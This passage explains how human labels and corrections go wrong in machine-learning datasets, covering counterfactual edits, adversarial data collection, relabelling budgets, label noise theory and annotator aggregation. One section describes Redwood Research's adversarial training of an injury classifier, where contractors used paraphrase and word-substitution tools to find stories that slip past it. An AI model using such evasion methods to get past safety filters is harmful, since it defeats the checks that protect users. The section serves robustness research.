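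However, two people may edit the same text in different places. When two workers rewrote the same film review, the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% in the longest reviews. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton kept one of the two versions at random. Keeping both might have covered more of the relevant words at no extra cost, at least for long texts.

Another option is to stop requiring small edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite film reviews with larger changes and more varied wording. In some settings, training on these rewrites gave better results than training on the human edits. Joshi and He suggest that a model generate varied edits and people only label them.

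### Correcting the model's explanation

A person can also tell the model which words are irrelevant. This approach is called explanatory interactive learning, and *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) describes an early version. The system picks an example as in active learning, but shows the user its prediction and an explanation, such as the words that most influenced the prediction. The user corrects the prediction if it is wrong. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the words that should not have mattered.

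Suppose the forum's classifier correctly flags "The referee is blind" and gives "referee" as its main reason. The owner marks "referee" as irrelevant. One way to train on this is to make copies of the comment with other words in that place ("The goalkeeper is blind", "The manager is blind") and give them all the same label. Another is to add a penalty to the loss:

loss = −log *p* + λ × (influence of the marked words)².

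The first term is the usual loss. The influence is how much the prediction changes when the marked words change slightly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveys this field, which includes methods for building new models and for debugging existing ones.

The user's explanation can be wrong in two ways, and the training methods above suggest the effect of each. If the user overlooks a shortcut, it keeps its influence on the model. The same omission is more harmful in counterfactual editing, where a relevant word that nobody edits loses influence it should have kept.

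Marking a relevant word as irrelevant is worse. If the owner marks "blind", the copies might read "The referee is late" and "The referee is Welsh", all labelled offensive. One wrong explanation then produces many wrong labels, each of which strengthens the shortcut. The penalty adds no new labels, but it teaches the model to ignore the one word that made the comment an insult. These effects are inferred from how the methods work, which doesn't show how often real users make either mistake.

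The system itself may well mislead users. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* warns that a model's explanations can be arbitrarily bad early in training and may draw the user's attention to irrelevant words. Users may also anchor on a suggested explanation, as annotators do on a suggested label.

### Searching for failures

Editing starts from examples the owner already has. In adversarial data collection, people write new inputs they expect the model to get wrong and supply the right answers, and the model then trains on these examples. Training this way made Dinan and colleagues' offensive-language classifier better at handling attacks but worse on ordinary comments.

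In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised experiment to test whether adversarially collected data make a model more robust in general. Workers wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages and marked the answers in the text. Some tried to fool one of two models and earned a bonus of 15 cents for each success, while others wrote questions without a model. All groups saw the same 10,000 passages. The experiment took seven months and cost about $50,000.

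Training RoBERTa on adversarial questions that had fooled BERT, rather than on ordinary questions, raised its share of exactly correct answers on three older adversarial test sets by 6 to 9 percentage points. But on 12 datasets from other sources, models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse than those trained on ordinary ones.

Part of the loss in accuracy comes from keeping only the questions that fooled the model, because a dataset containing only a model's failures is a distorted sample of the task. On questions from the dataset used to train the models in the loop, RoBERTa answered 51.0% exactly right after training on the new ordinary questions, and 41.4% after training on questions that had fooled BERT. It reached 50.6% after training on a random selection of the questions that workers wrote while trying to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded. Mixing in the original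 training data removed almost all of the gap between 51.0% and 41.4%, but the general pattern remained on the 12 other datasets.

A longer search gave a more favourable result. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected natural language inference data over 20 rounds. One group of workers wrote examples without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that was retrained after every round. At least three other people then labelled each example without seeing the writer's answer, and the researchers discarded examples with too little agreement.

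Ordinary examples produced the best model for the first four rounds but then stopped helping much, while adversarial examples kept improving the models trained on them. After 20 rounds, the model trained on examples written to fool a regularly retrained model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples. Experts wrote the roughly 1,000 test examples without a model, so the improvement did not simply come from practice at one kind of attack. Retraining matters because a trick that works in one round may fail in the next, which pushes workers to find new ones.

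Differences in method explain part of the apparent contradiction between the two studies. Kaushik and Kiela's workers faced only a model that never changed, which gave them little reason to vary their tricks. The tests also differed, since all the examples in the 20-round study, including those in the test, concerned the same ten paragraphs. Wallace and colleagues chose so few to imitate years of data collection on a small scale, but the result does not show that the gain carries over to new texts.

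### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research tried to use adversarial data to remove one kind of failure almost completely. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a language model continues a story by one sentence, and a classifier rejects any continuation that introduces an injury. An injury is anything at least as bad as a cut or bruise, including illness and death. The task stands in for settings in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

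The first classifier trained on 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Three rounds of attacks followed, with retraining after each:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 excerpts by hand, aiming for injuries that the classifier would miss.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased these attacks. The researchers kept 12,514 versions that still got past the classifier, and people labelled them.
3. Contractors rewrote 4,904 excerpts with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and listed replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the injury score.

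To keep the comparison fair, the researchers removed one ordinary excerpt for each attack they added, so every classifier trained on the same number of examples. They set the filter to reject any sentence with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%. This threshold rejected a quarter of the harmless continuations, but the system could generate replacements, and human raters found the filtered stories as good as the unfiltered ones.

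| | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 min | 44 min |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 min | 26 min |
| Injuries missed in a random sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless continuations rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Failures took about twice as long to find, and performance on ordinary text did not suffer, unlike in the experiment on offensive language. But a contractor with the tool could still find a failure in the final classifier in under half an hour. It is unclear from the random sample whether everyday failures became rarer, because two misses are too few to compare. The researchers estimated that the first classifier already let through only about one injury in 33,000 accepted continuations. Random checking would rarely find a failure at that rate, so 13 minutes per failure is fast.

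Most of the failures that contractors found in the final classifier were indirect, such as a sentence implying that a character's father had died earlier. A researcher using the same tool found a blatant one after about an hour, in which a character's heart explodes and he "died instantly", before the sentence moves on to camouflaged ships and disguised specialist pilots. Contractors only needed to write an injury that scored low enough, which is easiest with a borderline injury, so the training data contained many borderline cases and few blatant ones. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the odd style of the rewrites, which would make the same attack harder without making the classifier safer against others.

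Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, which suggests that most of the remaining failures predated the retraining.

Searching near the border also makes the oracle less reliable. Two people labelled every excerpt in the test data, and they disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary excerpts and 10.2% of the adversarial ones. If each excerpt has a right answer and the two people err independently at the same rate *e*, they disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), so the oracle's error rate is about 0.2% for ordinary excerpts and 5.4% for adversarial ones.

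In training, Ziegler and colleagues counted "unsure" as an injury and settled ties the same way. This deliberate systematic error suited a filter that could reject a quarter of all harmless sentences without making the stories worse. On the forum, the same rule would delete a quarter of the members' harmless comments.

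## When correction removes more errors than it adds

People make more mistakes on difficult examples, as the labellers of the adversarial stories did, and they may replace a correct label with a wrong one. A round of correction can therefore make a dataset worse.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a detector flags *m* examples with flag precision *p*, so *mp* of their labels are wrong. A person labels each one afresh, and the new label replaces the old one. If the oracle error rate on these examples is ε, the batch now contains *m*ε wrong labels. The number of errors has changed by

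*m*ε − *mp* = *m*(ε − *p*),

so correction cleans the data only if *p* is greater than ε.

Take a forum with 10,000 labels, 800 of them wrong, and a budget of 1,000 reviews.

| Batch of 1,000 | Oracle error rate | Errors outside the batch | Errors in the batch after review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, 500 labels wrong | 10% | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Flagged, 500 labels wrong | 30% | 300 | 300 | 600 |
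| Random, 80 labels wrong | 10% | 720 | 100 | 820 |

A careless reviewer removes 200 errors when a good detector selects the answers to review, but a much better reviewer working through a random batch of 1,000 answers adds a net 20. The random batch starts with 80 errors, and the reviewer's 10% error rate leaves it with 100.

The share of flagged labels that are actually wrong varies widely between datasets. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used confident learning to flag labels in ten well-known datasets. Five crowdworkers checked each flagged label selected for review. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, but the share was 90% for a set of sound clips, 54% for ImageNet and 20% for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

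In CIFAR-10, 54 of the 275 flagged labels were wrong. Wei and colleagues paid workers to label photographs from the same collection, and individual workers got about 18% of them wrong. One such worker, relabelling the 275 flagged images alone, would be expected to leave about 50 wrong labels where there had been 54, assuming the flagged images are no harder than the rest.

### Reviewers who accept or reject

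A reviewer who sees the old label makes two kinds of mistake at different rates. Let *s* be the share of wrong labels that are still wrong after the review, and *f* the share of right labels that the reviewer spoils. The number of errors then changes by

*m*[(1 − *p*)*f* − *p*(1 − *s*)],

and review helps only if *p*(1 − *s*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*. If both rates equal ε, this reduces to the earlier condition.

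Suppose the reviewer leaves 40% of wrong labels wrong and changes 5% of right ones to wrong. In the flagged batch, 200 of the 500 wrong labels remain and the reviewer adds 25 new errors, which leaves 525 errors in the whole dataset. In the random batch, 32 wrong labels remain and the reviewer adds 46 new errors, which leaves 798 in the whole dataset. This reviewer does little harm even in a random batch, but the 1,000 reviews reduce the total by only two errors.

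The same reviewer's error rate is 22.5% on the flagged batch and 7.8% on the random one only because the batches contain different shares of wrong labels. An error rate measured on one batch is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on another.

Correctors can miss a large share of errors. Beck and colleagues' participants did so with errors that they could spot only if they understood the reporting rules. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audited image collections with judges that missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found.

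ImageNet was built this way, with a program retrieving candidate images for each class and annotators checking them. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that this check could fail to identify the right label even when only one label fitted the image. Annotators may have been unable to correct certain errors, so the program's mistakes and biases may have largely determined which images ended up in each class.

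### Why flagged examples are harder

The hard examples in a flagged batch raise the reviewer's error rate. Suppose a reviewer gets 5% of easy comments and 30% of hard ones wrong. If 10% of all comments are hard, the reviewer's error rate across all comments is 7.5%. If 60% of the flagged comments are hard, the error rate on the flagged batch is 20%.

*Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022) gives the example of an image that could show either a wolf or a dog. Uncertainty-based selection tends to choose such images for labeling because they lie close to the boundary between the classes, so part of the budget goes to labels that are likely to be wrong.

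In the ImageNet check, Northcutt and colleagues counted 2,916 of the flagged labels as errors because fewer than three of the five workers endorsed them. A majority chose the label that the detector suggested in only 1,428 of these cases. In another 597, a majority said that both the old and the suggested label fit the image. In 293, a majority said that neither did, and in the remaining 598 there was no majority. About half of the errors therefore had no obvious replacement among the labels offered.

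A ranking can take this into account. Bernhardt and colleagues score each example by its loss minus the entropy of the model's prediction (a measure of how undecided the model is). If the model gives the stored label a probability of 0.05 and the only other class 0.95, the loss is 3.0, the entropy 0.2 and the score 2.8. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the score is only about 0.2. This ranking favours examples that are both likely to be wrong and easy to correct, so it should raise *p* and lower ε. But the reviewer reaches the hard cases last, if at all.

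### What the remaining errors cost

If the errors left after correction are random, a model can still learn the right rule, but it needs more examples. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains the classic result, due to Angluin and Laird, for tasks with two classes. Let every label have the same probability η of being wrong, and let a candidate rule be wrong on a share *R* of examples. The rule disagrees with the stored label if the label is right and the rule wrong, or the reverse:

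disagreement = (1 − η)*R* + η(1 − *R*) = η + (1 − 2η)*R*.

When 10% of the labels are wrong (η = 10%), a perfect rule disagrees with 10% of them, and a rule that is wrong 5% of the time disagrees with 14%. The gap between the two rules is 4 points, compared with 5 when every label is correct. It falls to 2 points at η = 30% and to zero at η = 50%.

The number of examples needed to detect a difference grows with one over the square of that difference. Random noise shrinks every difference by the factor 1 − 2η, so the data needed grow roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)². More exactly, suppose that one of *N* candidate rules is right and the learner picks the rule with the fewest disagreements. Its true error will be below *a*, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples is at least

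2 ln(2*N*/δ) / (*a*²(1 − 2η)²).

| Share of labels wrong | Data needed, relative to clean labels | Rough worth of 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.18 times | 8,460 clean labels |
| 6% | 1.29 times | 7,740 |
| 8% | 1.42 times | 7,060 |
| 10% | 1.56 times | 6,400 |
| 30% | 6.25 times | 1,600 |

By this measure, the reviewer who cut the forum's errors from 800 to 400 added the equivalent of about 1,400 clean labels, and the one who cut them to 600 added about 690.

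A better algorithm cannot avoid the factor of 1/(1 − 2η)². *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower limit on the number of examples needed that contains this factor, even for learners that receive their examples as quantum states. Such a learner could always measure the states to get ordinary noisy examples, so the limit also holds for ordinary learners.

This result depends on errors being spread evenly across examples. Diochnos contrasts such even noise with Massart noise, where each example has its own probability of a wrong label, always below one half, as when experts find some cases harder than others. Errors that remain after a round of correction are unlikely to be spread evenly, since they are the ones the detector missed or the reviewer got wrong. If they are also systematic, more data of the same kind will not help.

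### Wrong labels on chosen examples

*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why active learning is sensitive to wrong labels. The first, error exposure, is that the learner tends to select examples that people often mislabel. The second, error location, concerns the damage each error does once it is in the data.

A wrong label on an uncertain example shifts the decision boundary. A learner with a very small labelling budget may instead select typical examples, each of which represents its neighbours. Shafir (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, points out that a wrong label then misrepresents a whole neighbourhood. Suppose the forum's learner selects one Welsh comment to represent all 50. If that comment is mislabelled, the only Welsh label in the data is wrong, and the selection method treats Welsh as covered and selects no more Welsh comments.

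Selecting examples by uncertainty can partly repair labelling errors. According to *An Active Learning Framework for Constructing High-fidelity Mobility Maps* (2020), a mislabelled example often leads the method to request labels for nearby examples next. These new labels provide evidence for the right class if the error was random, but repeat the error if the oracle has a more basic fault.

Several methods take noise into account when choosing what to ask. Abraham and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Sample Noise Impact on Active Learning*, estimate how noisy each example is and avoid the noisy ones, which improved results but presumably leaves some hard cases unlabelled. Shafir's method, Noise-Aware Active Sampling, goes back to places where a label seems to have failed:

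1. Sort the labels collected so far into probably right and probably wrong.
2. Treat only the probably right ones as labelled, so that the area around a suspect label counts as uncovered again.
3. Choose a small batch of new examples on that basis, have the annotator label them, and return to step 1.

The method requests a label for a neighbour of the suspect example, which may be easier to label, instead of relabelling the example itself. A large network trained on a handful of labels marks almost everything as suspect, so Shafir detects suspect examples with a simple linear classifier, using image features that another network learned without labels.

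The method clearly improved results on photographs with uniform artificial errors, but with real human errors, its best version beat ordinary selection only slightly. In Shafir's plots, wrong human labels clustered together. This may explain the small margin, since a question about a neighbour of a wrongly labelled example is then likely to get another wrong answer.

Active learning can do worse than random selection even when the labels are perfect. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* shows that choosing examples near the boundary can fail in this way when the data have many features, and that noise makes the failure worse.

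### Asking the same annotator again

Al Forhad and Shi instead ask the same annotator to label the suspect example again, using the 20% of the budget that they reserve for relabelling. Their selection score first favours examples near the decision boundary, then gradually shifts towards examples whose labels contradict those of their neighbours. It can pick the same example up to three times.

In the main tests, a simulated annotator replaced 30% of labels with a random wrong class. Late in training, relabelling by this score gave better classifiers than relabelling at random:

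| Dataset | Random relabelling | Targeted relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 88% | 95% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 69% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 43% | 47% |

Another experiment on the digits used more realistic errors, with the annotator confusing similar digits such as 1 and 7. After 50 rounds, accuracy was 70.1% when the whole budget went on new examples and 84.9% with targeted relabelling. ActiveLab, the older method for choosing between new labels and second opinions, reached 83.7% and had been ahead in rounds 25 and 35.

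The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Al Forhad and Shi argue that repeated relabelling guarantees a lower error rate, and they calculate the probability that an example is still wrong after *k* relabellings from the Poisson distribution,

P(*k*) = e^(−α) α^*k* / *k*!,

where α is the annotator's error rate. But this formula gives the probability of exactly *k* errors when α errors are expected in total, however many times the annotator answers. With *k* = 0 and α = 0.3 it gives 74%, although a label that nobody has rechecked is wrong 30% of the time.

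If the annotator's errors are independent, the probability that all *k* new answers are wrong is α^*k*. The probability that the stored label is wrong also depends on how the answers are used. If each new label replaces the old one, the stored label is the last answer, which is wrong with probability α regardless of *k*.

| Relabellings | Poisson formula | All new answers wrong | Stored label wrong, if the newest replaces the old |
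|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 9% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 30% |

Repetition helps only if the system uses the extra answers, either by taking a majority vote or by using a detector that sends an example back only while its label looks wrong. With a perfect detector and three attempts, the label would stay wrong only 2.7% of the time. Al Forhad and Shi's system can work this way because it can reselect an example, so its gains probably come from the detector rather than from repetition itself.

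They also claim that asking one annotator repeatedly is equivalent to asking several annotators with the same average error rate. But a person who misreads a sarcastic comment will probably misread it again next week, while a colleague may not. Their simulation doesn't capture this because it draws the annotator's errors at random each time.

Some of the results are hard to explain. Random relabelling by the same annotator has *p* = ε = 30%, so it should leave the number of errors unchanged on average, and it uses a fifth of the budget. Yet it led to higher accuracy than using the whole budget for new examples, 74.2% against 70.1% in the test with similar digits. The reported correction rate is also lower than expected. Early on with MNIST, random relabelling reportedly found 57% of the wrong labels and corrected 14%, although an annotator who is right 70% of the time should have corrected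 about 40%. The accuracy figures support targeted relabelling, but they do not establish how it works.

### Reviewers who err less than labellers

*Deep Active Learning with Noisy Oracle in Object Detection* (Schubert, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2024) also divides a budget between new labels and review, but for models that draw boxes around objects and name them. Its simulated labellers got 20% of boxes wrong, half by missing an object and half by naming the wrong class. Its simulated reviewers were wrong only 5% of the time. The paper's reason for the lower rate is that a reviewer concentrates on one box, whereas a labeller has to find and name everything in a new image. Drawing a new box and reviewing a suggested error each used the same amount of the budget.

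The results below are for one detection model on artificial images of handwritten characters, with a budget of 4,000 units. The score is mean average precision, which reaches 100 only if the model finds and names every object without false alarms.

| Use of the budget | Score |
|---|---|
| All on new, randomly chosen images | 77.4 |
| 80% on random images, 20% on reviewing the highest losses | 80.9 |
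| 80% on uncertain images, 20% on reviewing the highest losses | 82.9 |

Spending 10% to 20% on review worked about equally well. At 30% the advantage over no review had disappeared, and at 40% review made the model worse. More than 90% of the flags for missed objects were correct. For wrong classes, the share of correct flags started at 50% or a little more and rose as the model improved.

Reviewing randomly chosen labels gave worse models than no review, even though it passes the break-even test, *p* > ε. Up to 20% of the labels in a random batch are wrong and the reviewer errs 5% of the time, so 100 reviews remove up to 15 errors on net. But the same money buys 100 new boxes, about 80 of them right, and these improved the models more. With a fixed budget, *p* > ε is necessary but not sufficient, because review also has to improve the model more than the best other use of the money.

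The 5% reviewer error rate is an assumption, and experiments with people give reasons to doubt it. Beck and colleagues' reviewers missed far more than 5% of even the simplest errors, and in Penquitt and colleagues' test on street scenes, reviewers who answered a single question about each box did more harm than good. At a flag precision of 50%, reviewers who erred as often as the labellers, at 20%, would remove 30 errors per 100 reviews instead of 45, so the best share to spend on review would probably be smaller. The simulated errors were also independent of the image, which makes them easier to detect than human ones.

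### Estimating the oracle error rate

The most direct way to measure ε is to mix examples with gold labels into the reviewer's work without marking them. These examples have to resemble the flagged ones, because error rates measured on different examples can be misleading. *Hard or Mislabeled?* estimated the share of wrong labels in parts of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, by adjusting its judges' verdicts for their known error rates. The estimates ranged from 42% to 87% when those rates were measured on four sets of ImageNet images, and the estimate was 48% when they were measured against human labels.

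For accept-or-reject review, some gold examples should have wrong labels and others correct ones, because *s* and *f* need separate estimates. Small samples give imprecise estimates. A reviewer who gets 10 of 100 gold examples wrong could have a true error rate from about 5% to 18%. With 40 wrong out of 400, the range is about 7% to 13%.

Without gold labels, the owner can have a batch labelled twice. With two classes and independent errors at the same rate, the chance of disagreement is 2ε(1 − ε), as with the adversarial stories. Solving for ε gives

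ε = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

Agreement of 82% gives √0.64 = 0.8 and ε = 10%. It would also fit one pass that errs 2% of the time and another that errs about 17% of the time, so the formula applies only when the people have similar skill.

The formula depends even more on the two passes making independent errors. Suppose both passes make the same mistake on 5% of the comments and err independently at 5% on the rest. Each pass then has a true error rate of 9.75%, but the two agree on 91% of the comments, so the formula gives 4.7%. Shared mistakes are more likely when the same person does both passes. Agreement is therefore more useful for detecting a careless reviewer than for showing that a consistent reviewer is accurate.

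A model can provide another estimate of the noise rate, η. The formula for disagreement under random noise implies that a perfect rule disagrees with the labels at exactly this rate. Diochnos describes how a learner can use the lowest disagreement it finds as an estimate of η, provided that one of its candidate rules is right and the errors are random. A real model's own mistakes raise the estimate, and any annotators' mistakes it has learned lower it.

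### Wrong labels in the test set

The test labels used to check whether a correction worked also contain errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten datasets they studied, and about 6% in the ImageNet validation set. These are lower limits because workers checked only the labels that a detector had flagged. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated the same ImageNet set and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. A third of the images needed more than one label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet class. They argue that annotation on this scale cannot be finished in one pass because annotators discover problems with the definitions only as they work.

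Random label errors in a two-class test set do limited damage. The better of two models still tends to score higher, and the true error rate can be calculated if the rate of label errors is known. For example, if 10% of the labels are wrong and a model's predictions differ from 18% of all the labels, its true error rate is (0.18 − 0.10)/(1 − 2 × 0.10), or 10%.

Test-label errors that depend on the example can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose classifier A is wrong on 4% of comments, all of them ambiguous, and 40% of the test labels for those comments are wrong. Classifier B is wrong on 2%, all of them plain comments with correct labels, and the two classifiers agree on the rest. A's mistakes lower its score by only 0.8 points, because many of them match a wrong label, while B's lower its score by the full 2 points. A therefore scores higher, although it makes twice as many mistakes.

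When Northcutt and colleagues corrected real errors in the test labels of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the overall ranking of models did not change. But on the examples that had been mislabeled, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. If the share of such examples in ImageNet's test data rose by 6%, the small network ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

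A very high score can mean that a model has copied errors in the labels. According to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), about 10.5% of the labels in RVL-CDIP, a widely used collection of scanned documents, are wrong. A model that scores 98.8% disagrees with only 1.2% of the labels. If the test set has the same share of errors as the whole collection, the model must reproduce at least 89% of them, and its true accuracy cannot exceed 90.7%. Copying these errors is easy because about 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data.

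Wrong labels also spread from one dataset to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that some newer language model benchmarks had copied wrong labels unchanged from older datasets. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

The effect on an overall score can still be small. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited the test portion of HH-RLHF, a set of paired chatbot answers in which people marked the better one. An AI model, not a person, confirmed 191 errors among about 8,500 pairs. Many of these pairs had the worse answer marked as better, but repairing or removing all 191 raised the score of a model trained on the uncorrected data only from 68.5% to 69.2%.

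The damage is hardest to notice when the same reviewer corrects both the training and the test labels. If the reviewer marks harmless sarcasm as offensive in both, and such comments make up 3% of the data, a model that learns the mistake scores 3 percentage points higher in test accuracy than one that gets those comments right. The corrections then seem to have improved the model. Guo's relabelling of a company's text data had this weakness, and only labels from an independent source would expose such mistakes.

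Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the evaluation labels to an acceptable level before working on the training set. In their example, noisy validation labels made the worse of two models score higher. Relabelling the most suspicious 10% of the validation set put the better model ahead, but only by 49.97% to 49.90%. Relabelling 20% increased its lead to 0.6 points, far short of the true lead of 4.1. They also advise choosing the suspicious labels with a model that is trained only on the test set and is not a candidate, since otherwise the corrections could favour the models being tested.

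## Combining annotators who disagree

Asking one reviewer again and again leaves that reviewer's habits in the data. Several people can do better than any one of them, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose three people label every forum comment as offensive or not, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is wrong when two of them err or all three do:

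3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%.

Now suppose another 5% of comments mislead everyone, perhaps because they use an insult no labeller knows. On the remaining 95%, the labellers err independently as before.

| Votes per comment | Wrong, if all errors are independent | Wrong, if 5% of comments mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.1% |

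The last column never falls below 5%, however many people vote. The owner cannot find the comments behind this 5% by looking for disagreement, because the votes on them are unanimous. When most people misread a comment, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 60% of people misread a comment, a majority vote among nine people is wrong 73% of the time.

Taking the majority of three labels for each photograph cut the error rate of Wei and colleagues' labellers from about 18% to 9%. If the labellers had erred independently and spread their mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes, three votes (with ties broken at random) would have cut it to about 6%.

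### The Dawid–Skene model

A majority vote counts a careless worker's label as much as a careful one's. Dawid and Skene proposed the standard remedy in 1979. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. Their model gives each annotator a separate noise transition matrix, called a confusion table, which holds the probability of each label for each true class.

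Anyone who knew the true labels could fill in these tables by counting, and anyone who knew the tables could work out the most probable labels. Since the owner knows neither, the method alternates between the two, as *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes. A common way to run it is as follows:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional true label for every comment.
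2. Count how often each annotator gave each label to each class, and how common each class is.
3. For each comment, multiply the share of a class by the probability that each annotator would give the label they gave if that class were the true one. Do this for every class and rescale the results to add up to 1.
4. Recount the tables, with a comment that is 63% likely to be offensive counting as 0.63 of an offensive comment.
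5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara label 100 comments, with these invented results:

| Who said "offensive" | Comments |
|---|---|
| All three | 10 |
| Ann and Ben | 14 |
| Ann and Cara | 14 |
| Ben and Cara | 2 |
| Only Ann | 3 |
| Only Ben | 3 |
| Only Cara | 3 |
| Nobody | 51 |

By majority vote, 40 comments are offensive. Ann caught 38 of them (95%), while Ben and Cara caught 26 each (65%). Each of the three also marked 3 of the 60 harmless comments as offensive (5%). For a comment that only Ann called offensive, step 3 gives

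offensive: 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.047

not offensive: 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.027,

so the comment is offensive with a probability of about 63%, although two of the three people said otherwise. Ben and Cara each miss about a third of offensive comments, which makes their "not offensive" weak evidence. After the recount in step 4, Ann's rate of false alarms falls from 5% to 2.7% and the others' rate of catching offensive comments falls from 65% to 61%. In the next round, the probability rises to 81%.

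The method is not guaranteed to find the best solution, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* notes that the quality of the method's answer is hard to characterise in general. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that the method also ignores how difficult each item is, so it assumes Ann is as likely to misjudge a plain insult as a sarcastic one.

### When annotators share mistakes

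The multiplication in step 3 is valid only if annotators err independently given the true label, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states. Suppose Ann is wrong 10% of the time, Ben is wrong 20% of the time, and Cara copies Ben. The majority vote is then always Ben's answer. Step 2 estimates that Ben and Cara never err, and that Ann is the poor annotator because she disagrees with them on 26% of comments. Step 3 changes nothing, since the tables rule out any error by Ben or Cara. The final labels are wrong 20% of the time, so the owner would have done better to use only Ann's.

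Few annotators copy each other outright, but two annotators can make the same mistake because they see the same wrong suggestion on the screen or are both unfamiliar with a dialect. The model then counts their shared mistake as two separate pieces of evidence.

Language-model annotators raise the same difficulty. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the Dawid–Skene model to combine labels from two of them and assumed that their errors were independent, although models trained on similar text may well share mistakes. It did start the tables from 400 human gold labels, which was a sensible precaution because gold labels can reveal shared mistakes.

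### Choosing who labels what

Estimates of each person's accuracy can also help before anyone labels anything. Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, collect a single label per example and choose who should give it. They assume that the chance of a wrong label, ε, rises with the model's uncertainty about the example, *e* (its entropy, capped at 1), and falls with the labeller's accuracy, *a*. One function of this kind is

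ε = *e* × (1 − *a*).

Suppose two comments have uncertainties of 0.8 and 0.2, and two labellers have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6. If the better labeller gets the more uncertain comment, each label has an 8% chance of being wrong. If the assignments are swapped, the chances are 32% for the more uncertain comment and 2% for the other. Ahadi and colleagues prove that the highest chance of error on any example is minimised when the most accurate labeller takes as many of the most uncertain examples as their time allows, and each next most accurate labeller does the same with the examples that remain. This holds for any formula for the chance of error that rises with uncertainty and falls with accuracy, so the owner only needs to rank the labellers and examples correctly.

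The full method, OLAS, also skips an example if the next labeller in line is too likely to get it wrong. When the limit on that likelihood is 20%, the labeller with an accuracy of 0.6 is given no comments with an uncertainty above 0.5.

In simulations on five public datasets, OLAS outperformed the other methods by large margins. On heart disease records, it reached an F1 of 77.8, against 40.4 for the next best method. But the simulation made a label wrong whenever ε reached 0.2, and OLAS accepted only labels with ε of at most 0.2, so it received almost no wrong labels. Ahadi and colleagues acknowledge that the two rules are not independent.

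A test on music clips is more informative. It used 2,946 genre labels from 44 crowdworkers, whose average accuracy was 73%. A full confusion table for each worker would have had 3,960 free entries for ten genres, more than there were labels, so one accuracy figure per worker was a reasonable simplification. The final F1 scores were:

| Choice of clips | Random labeller | Labeller chosen by accuracy |
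|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Most uncertain | 67.1 | 69.0 |

Choosing the labeller added two to three points. OLAS scored 68.2, so its rule for skipping examples brought no further gain here. Majority voting scored only 57.7, partly because it uses several labels on each example and so covers far fewer examples. The workers had labelled less than a tenth of the possible worker–clip pairs, and the fitted noise model supplied most of the labels used in the test. In a final test, on Ford warranty claims with simulated labellers, the advantage over the best alternatives was not statistically significant.

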